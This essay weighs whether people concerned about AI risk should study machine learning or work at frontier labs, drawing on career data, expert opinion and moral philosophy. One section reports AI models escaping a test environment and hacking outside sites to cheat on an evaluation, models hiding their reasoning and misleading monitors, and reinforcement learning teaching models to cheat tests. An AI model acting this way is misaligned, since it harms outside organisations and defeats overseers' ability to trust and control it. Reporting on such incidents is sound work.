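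Few people who study machine learning go on to a job at a frontier lab. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for safety work, received 571 applications for its summer 2026 session, and 26 people finished. Six of them had full-time safety jobs lined up, all offered before the course began. Another six were applying for specific jobs, and two of those openings came directly from attending the course.

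MATS, a larger programme, pairs research fellows with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 session, and MATS made about 120 offers. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applicants in practice need some tangible research output. Private study alone is therefore unlikely to secure a place.

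Most MATS graduates who report back are working on safety. In early 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an earlier survey that reached 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four sessions, and found that 78% of the respondents were doing alignment research. MATS also listed three alumni who worked on capabilities. Two were at Anthropic, at least one of them on the team that pretrains its models.

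Alumni who have left safety work have less reason to answer such surveys, so the true share may be lower. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses more than 600 alumni of several programmes, but does not establish how many are still in safety work one, two or three years later, or which labs each programme's alumni join. ARENA selects applicants partly on how likely they are to choose safety over general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

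When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone working through a textbook at home gets the skills but not the other three, which is one reason so few of the millions who study machine learning end up at a frontier lab.

### Eleven opinions on capabilities jobs

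80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked 22 well-informed people whether somebody who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that makes AI more capable. *Anonymous advice* contains the answers of the eleven who replied, which date from 2023 or earlier, but the arguments have hardly changed since.

The strictest expert thought that nobody had a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world, and that it was therefore unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release code, or even show off results that might attract more people to the field. The expert still thought readers could work in the industry, at a company that keeps its research private and stays away from the frontier.

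Another opponent put the objection in terms of time. Suppose humanity has five years between the invention of AGI and somebody destroying the world with it, and some alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one. Researchers could do half of the work in the five years after AGI arrives, but they would need ten years before it arrives to do the other half. Anyone who makes AGI arrive sooner leaves them less time for that earlier work.

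One expert thought that a junior employee at a lab probably does more good by gaining skills than harm by advancing capabilities. Another noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. A third believed that a few researchers account for much of the progress. If so, that average may understate the effect of hiring the people labs most want.

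The expert whose answer was most useful for a learner distinguished between kinds of capabilities work. This expert worried about research that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, such as better optimizers, and advised against doing it just to build a career. Muon is this kind of work. The expert did not put most academic machine learning in this category, and told students "don't sweat it" because the vast majority of their projects don't matter much. The expert's advice to them was to choose the project that would teach them the most.

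None of the 11 experts advised against studying machine learning. The one who came closest to warning about reimplementation thought that basic capabilities work at a small lab was probably fine, but that nobody should reproduce GPT-4 and release it in a way that bypassed OpenAI's safeguards.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) advises people to avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership a great deal. This includes jobs in sales, marketing and human resources, because they also help the company move faster. But the article regards some jobs in safety research, security and policy as among the best anywhere for reducing the risk. Koehler (2024) announced a major revision of the article and explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about working for frontier labs.

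The revised advice says that work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, is less likely to bring dangerous AI closer. That part is now outdated, because reinforcement learning at that stage has since driven much of the progress. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Whether doctoral students should hold back

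A doctorate falls between private study and a job because the student normally has to publish original results. According to Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares discourages capabilities research in general. Soares thinks alignment can progress without it because researchers could study the many existing AI systems that they don't understand.

307th, the critic of "individual withdrawal", took the opposite view in the comments on another essay by Soares. 307th wrote that AGI would arrive slightly later if OpenAI stopped its research, but that the effect would be about zero if one bright PhD student stopped. However, a student who avoids every promising idea also doesn't learn why most of them don't work. 307th had tried many such ideas and usually learned that they failed or that somebody had already published them.

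307th also imagined that the 20% of capabilities researchers who worry most about alignment left the field. Progress might slow by 5 to 10%, but the remaining researchers would be those least inclined to take the danger seriously when AGI came close. Those percentages are guesses, and the argument is about a mass departure, so we can infer little from it about one student.

A commenter more sympathetic to Soares objected to treating a small effect as zero. By that standard, one person's effect on alignment is also close to zero, yet people still have to choose what to contribute to. The commenter suggested trying ideas freely and not publishing any important capabilities results. A hobbyist can do that, but a doctoral student who has to publish can't do it very often, so the commenter advised students against seeking out topics on the critical path to AGI.

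The two disagreed less than it first seems. The second commenter also thought most doctorates in machine learning contribute nothing meaningful to the most capable systems, and recommended reimplementing existing results as a way to learn. They disagreed about the few students whose research could make large models much cheaper to train, and those students can usually choose another topic without giving up the degree.

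### The case against safety jobs, and for them

Some critics object even to jobs meant to make AI safer. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues build. Ellen adds that methods for inspecting and controlling models also make those models easier to sell, and that a study of a dangerous ability may give a colleague the idea of building it. Managers can move a safety researcher to other work. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealistic people and win over politicians.

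If safety research can't keep up with the systems' complexity, it is futile outside the labs too, so that objection is hardly a reason to avoid a particular employer. The objection about selling is better supported. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, began as a way to control models and helped make chatbots a commercial success. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk overall.

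*Several promising software engineers have asked me* also tells people not to work at a frontier lab, even to learn. It argues that the labs' hiring standards are so high that anybody they accept could already do good research elsewhere. Anthropic's fellowship is a counterexample, because it takes people without experience in machine learning and gives them mentors.

People who defend these jobs mostly point to access. A safety researcher inside a lab can study models that nobody outside has, with far more compute, and can talk to the people who decide whether to release them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a lab's safety team, adds that useful results from inside a lab can be put into practice more directly. An outsider depends on somebody at the lab to read the work, believe it and act on it. Access also let Chen and colleagues test their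 agents' method on an unfinished version of Claude.

But the same author observes that most promising approaches to safety began outside the labs, which adopted them later. For example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives the fullest defence of taking such a job. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, after almost seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles that describe how Claude should behave. He made the move even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, or that a wiser world would allow any of them to build it.

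He took the job because other companies will carry on regardless, and because a frontier lab can do things others can't, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He also thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so his decision doesn't depend entirely on that judgement. A critic in the comments replied that he could have been highly effective working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies instead.

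Carlsmith's argument covers a specific job for which he was unusually well prepared. It gives much less support to someone who joins a lab to make training more efficient and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues. One commenter on Ellen's post defended that plan, because managers may find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team, who is expected to raise concerns. 80,000 Hours, however, advises against making influence over a company's culture a main reason for joining. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 because they felt that the company wasn't supporting their work.

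### What lab staff were dealing with in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two of them escaped from a test environment and broke into the site to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both labs informed the European Commission before telling the public, officials say in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

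The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly this month, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Nobody has reported catastrophic damage from these attacks. But a person who joins either lab to make its agents more capable will be improving systems that have already attacked outside organisations, whereas the student's small language model can't break into anything.

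Many employees also have doubts. The sources who described unreleased models as hard to control said staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* explains two of their concerns. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on tests. The most advanced models also increasingly hide their reasoning, and some have given human monitors false explanations.

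Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees still fear that executives will put profit first.

The people who spoke to Axios, which broke the story, are probably more worried than most of their colleagues, but the story shows that a job at a lab doesn't always make people complacent. It also supports the argument for having concerned people inside labs, because outsiders would otherwise know much less about these models. In response, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly.

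### Whether a later decision can be trusted

Finishing a machine-learning course does not commit a person to working at a frontier lab. They could go on to test models at a government institute, do academic research, build medical software or keep machine learning as a hobby. It makes sense to leave the decision about working at a lab until one offers them a job, because by then they will know which team the job is for, how the company has behaved and how dangerous its models have become.

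The weakness in this advice is that a person's values may change before they decide. One of the 11 experts would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to gain skills, made friends there, came to admire the systems and ended up believing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another had noticed that people at these labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to wishful thinking and social pressure.

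Financial incentives have the same effect. Lab employees often receive shares gradually over several years, so leaving early is expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it. Carlsmith accepts that his pay could distort his judgement and plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

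All of this is testimony, and it is hard to separate people whose views changed at a lab from those who joined because they were already optimistic. People can also change their minds for good reasons. ARENA's surveys are closer to a measurement, although they concern a different environment. After five weeks among safety researchers, participants' confidence that technical safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. The course is meant to have this effect, but if five weeks around such colleagues can change people's views that much, several years at a lab with a large salary could plausibly change them more.

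Some people have also resisted, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training models. A change of mind that late is a poor safeguard for anyone who thinks the work itself is harmful.

A learner can prepare for this before they have a job offer. They could write down which kinds of work they would refuse and what would make them resign, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI. The expert who imagined someone drifting at a lab recommended keeping friends who worry about the risk and continuing to read about it. 80,000 Hours also advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company and to make sure they can afford to leave. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed on what he could publish without its approval. He said that if he could no longer write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

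## Whether a small chance of harm is a reason not to study

On the earlier estimates, a year of private study brings dangerous AI closer by an average of about 0.008 seconds. Even an effect this small may be worth caring about, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people.

### Why a tiny chance can still count

The philosopher Derek Parfit criticised this kind of rounding in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when the outcome affects a great many people, or when people take the same chance many times. He gives the example of a voter in a large swing state, who has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit to one American, which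 may well be worth a trip to the polls. He also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore every risk of one in a million. If there were many reactors, each with many parts that ran this risk every day, there would fairly soon be a disaster.

The student's chance is larger than the voter's. In the earlier table, the chance of finding a new technique is one in a million and the chance that a leading developer adopts it is one in ten, so the combined chance is one in 10 million.

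Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, losing a year would add 80 million expected deaths, and losing a second would add about 2.5. The one percentage point is an invented figure, used to illustrate the calculation.

| Person | Expected advance from a year's work | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
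| Student, studying privately | 0.008 seconds | 0.02 |
| Hobbyist who publishes | 8 seconds | 20 |
| Lab researcher | 1 hour | 9,000 |

The student's figure is equivalent to a 1 in 50 chance of killing one person. Few people would take up a hobby with that risk, so the student can't dismiss the worry just because 0.008 seconds sounds short.

### When tiny chances take over

Reasoning like this can also lead to absurd conclusions. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who offers Pascal a deal. The mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

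*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub, where the mugger wants a pint of beer. This mugger's argument is much closer to the student's worry because it relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it.

The student's position differs somewhat from Pascal's, because one in 10 million is a billion times more likely than one in 10 quadrillion. The estimate also has some basis in course enrolments and known discoveries. But it is the product of several guesses, and counting future generations can make the stakes a million times larger. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, which the student should do too.

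More importantly, the sum counts only harm. An earlier catastrophe is worse partly because people working on safety have less time, so we can also measure the benefit of an extra safety researcher in time. Suppose 2,000 people work on safety. If dangerous AI arrives a year sooner, the world loses 2,000 person-years of their work. One extra person-year is then worth a delay of 1/2,000 of a year, or about 4.4 hours.

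If q is the chance that a student will later do a year of safety work, the benefit outweighs the harm of studying when

q × 4.4 hours > 0.008 seconds

This is true if q is more than about one in 2 million. Even if an extra researcher is worth only a hundredth as much as the average one, q needs to be only one in 20,000. Larger stakes don't change the comparison, since they multiply both sides equally.

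The balance is less favorable if we include the chance that a learner later takes a job making AI more capable. The earlier estimate for this was about one second per person enrolled in Andrew Ng's course. To make up for that, one in 16,000 would have to do a year of safety work, or about 250 of the 4 million who enrolled. That seems achievable, but if an extra researcher contributes only a hundredth as much as the average one, it would take 25,000 people. So what learners do afterwards matters much more than the course.

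An extra researcher may contribute less than the average one, because some alignment problems may take a fixed number of years to solve, however many people work on them. Recruiting more people would not make up for lost time on those problems.

### If someone else would do it anyway

Parfit's chapter partly supports the reply that somebody else would have done the same thing. He describes 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform, and four are already willing. A fifth person who joins them could claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, but could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Parfit concludes that an act should be judged by the difference it makes rather than by a share of the total. By that standard, someone who publishes a technique a month before a rival would have is responsible for making it available a month earlier.

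Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, gives a harder case. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

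Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's happiness, would find it obvious that George should accept. Williams does not find it obvious, because utilitarian reasoning leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. He also considers whether a utilitarian could justify refusing because accepting would make George feel terrible or set a bad example, and concludes that neither effect would be enough.

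A capabilities job at a frontier lab is very similar. The applicant may think the work itself is wrong, and another candidate may worry less about the risk. Even if hiring the worried applicant would lead to a slightly better result, the applicant would be the one making the models more capable, and on Williams's view this matters.

If a student drops an online course, no keener student takes their place, and completing the exercises doesn't improve anybody's weapons or models. Nothing in Williams's story suggests that George should never have studied chemistry, since his problem began when somebody offered him the job.

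Williams also objects that utilitarianism lets other people's projects determine our own decisions almost without limit. Someone who loves mathematics but gives up machine learning because of what OpenAI is doing has let OpenAI's projects determine their decision. Williams doesn't claim that a personal project always comes first, but his argument supports studying at least as much as abstaining.

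### If everyone did the same

Asking "what if everyone did this?" can reveal harm that is invisible in one person's case, but it reveals little here. If each of the 4 million people who enrolled in Ng's course brought dangerous AI 0.008 seconds closer, together they would bring it about nine hours closer.

A person might still be complicit in harm without making any difference to it. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet both have clearly acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. So if two people independently published the same dangerous method in the same week, neither could use the other as an excuse. Meta's team and kaiokendev came close to doing this with a harmless method, linear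 interpolation.

Parfit says the set is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If it didn't have to be the smallest, we could add anyone to it, such as the dancer Fred Astaire, who is Parfit's example. If everybody at the frontier labs had acted differently, the labs would have built nothing dangerous, whatever students did at home, so the students don't belong to the group.

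Lab employees have a weaker defence. A lab with thousands of staff could manage without any one of them, just as four people on the platform could save the miners without a fifth. Parfit says that when five stand on it, they save the miners together, although no single one of them is necessary. He admits that his definition of the group needs another clause to cover this case.

A student who pays for a lab's model does become one of the customers whose money helps train the next one. But this objection applies only to the subscription, and the student can avoid it by using an open-weight model.

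### What the field loses when worried people leave

If everyone who worried about AI stopped learning about it, people who worried less would very likely build the same systems. Progress would stop only if the worried people were indispensable.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 of a million learners are worried about catastrophe. One in 1,000 of the worried learners later works on safety, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. That makes 100 + 90 = 190 safety workers. If all the worried learners drop out, the number of learners falls by 10%, but the number of safety workers falls by 53%.

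If people avoid studying machine learning, the loss extends beyond research. An official who has trained even a small model will more easily understand what a limit on training compute would cover, and a journalist who has done the same will have a better idea of what to ask when a lab announces a new result.

In Yonatan Cale's LessWrong thread, the commenter who had ranked jobs told readers to stop contributing to research that pushes the boundary of AI. Another commenter replied that nobody yet knows how to build an aligned AI, and that finding out will require that kind of research. The second commenter therefore thought it was counterproductive to tell worried people to "self-select out".

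The first commenter answered that it is fairly easy to tell alignment research from capabilities research, and that it was prudent to avoid capabilities research while plenty of alignment tasks remained. The other doubted this, and guessed that stopping a model from producing racist text has a lot in common with stopping it from murdering everyone. They disagreed about which research to do, but a student needs much the same basic training to follow either person's advice.

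For most students, though, the loss from not studying is also very small, because they were never going to work on safety or AI policy. They can reasonably decide for ordinary reasons, such as whether they enjoy the subject or need the skills for work.

### Safety research that made AI more capable

The two kinds of research can be hard to separate. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method based on people's ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. But he guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he may have brought powerful AI "a few days" closer.

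Christiano argues that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can work productively on harder problems, and that others would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway. A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had been worth something like $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT's conversational format and easy access mattered much more, and that people would soon have noticed how good the models were.

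A few days over about three years is roughly a day per year, far more than the 4.4 hours of benefit assumed for an average year of safety work. Someone as influential as Christiano presumably also contributes much more than average to safety, but the comparison shows that we can't assume every safety job does more good than harm.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further, claiming that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" shorten timelines. One of its examples is interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), which also helps developers build faster. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models.

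Other evidence is weaker. Some safety researchers worried that interpretability had led to H3, a new model design, but a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought the H3 paper shouldn't change anybody's mind much. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* that interpreting particular networks had so far led to very few capability gains, but they warned that this might be only because the tools were not yet good enough to help with alignment either.

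### Why well-meaning people publish too much

A student who comes to regret studying can stop, but deleting a dangerous result after posting it doesn't remove the copies other people have made.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even when everybody means well. Suppose N people have independently discovered the same thing. Each will publish it only if they believe that doing so would be good for the world. If publication would actually be harmful, and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

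P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, if the true value of publishing is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive.

| People who could publish | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

With ten people, publication is very likely even though most of them would probably oppose it. The most optimistic person decides for everybody.

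Something similar happened with GPT-2. Connor Leahy asked for arguments against releasing his copy of the model, then kept it private. Two months later, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own copy in *OpenGPT-2*, so Leahy's decision kept only his copy from the public.

He did learn something about his model by asking other people. In *Addendum*, he admits to several beginner's mistakes in testing it. With OpenAI's help, he found that it scored 109 on one standard test, where lower is better and the original scored 8.6. Gokaslan and colleagues also tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about details of the model and its evaluation, without success.

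Withholding a model like GPT-2 would have gained only a few years. One copy of it cost about $50,000 in computing, and by June 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anybody could train a model of its class for around $20. But a few years could be valuable if the model were dangerous and people used the time to prepare. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes the model's gradual publication as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

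### When to ask before posting

One way to counter the curse is to require a stronger reason to publish when more people could do so. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a simple case in which the true values of different results vary as widely as people's errors in estimating them. A person acting alone should publish if their estimate is above zero. If two people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

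Nobody can measure the value of a blog post this precisely, so it is easier to ask for other opinions. Averaging k independent estimates divides the typical error by √k. If the four people in the example pool their judgements, the error halves, and the chance of wrongly publishing falls from 50% to 2%. If they don't know about one another and each consults three separate friends, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. The improvement will be smaller if the friends all read the same forum and make the same mistakes.

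This suggests that learners should consult two or three knowledgeable people before posting a result that contains something readers couldn't easily find elsewhere and that could make powerful models much cheaper, more capable or easier to misuse. A course project or a reimplementation of a public method doesn't need this check, but a copy of something a lab has deliberately withheld might. If other people seem to have had the same result for some time without publishing it, that is another reason to ask.

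Asking others about a result can itself spread it. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky work to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely. A learner can begin by describing what the result would let people do, without explaining how. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, thinks it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish.

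Very few learners will need the rule. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that newcomers without a mentor often worry about this far too much. He thinks their first project probably won't produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance", and that they should concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoy it.

Deferring to others has dangers too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They reply that we may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right more readily than those who did damage.

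Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person could block useful work. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act, which prevents a single optimist or pessimist from deciding. If a learner's advisers are evenly split, waiting makes sense because the learner can still publish next month.
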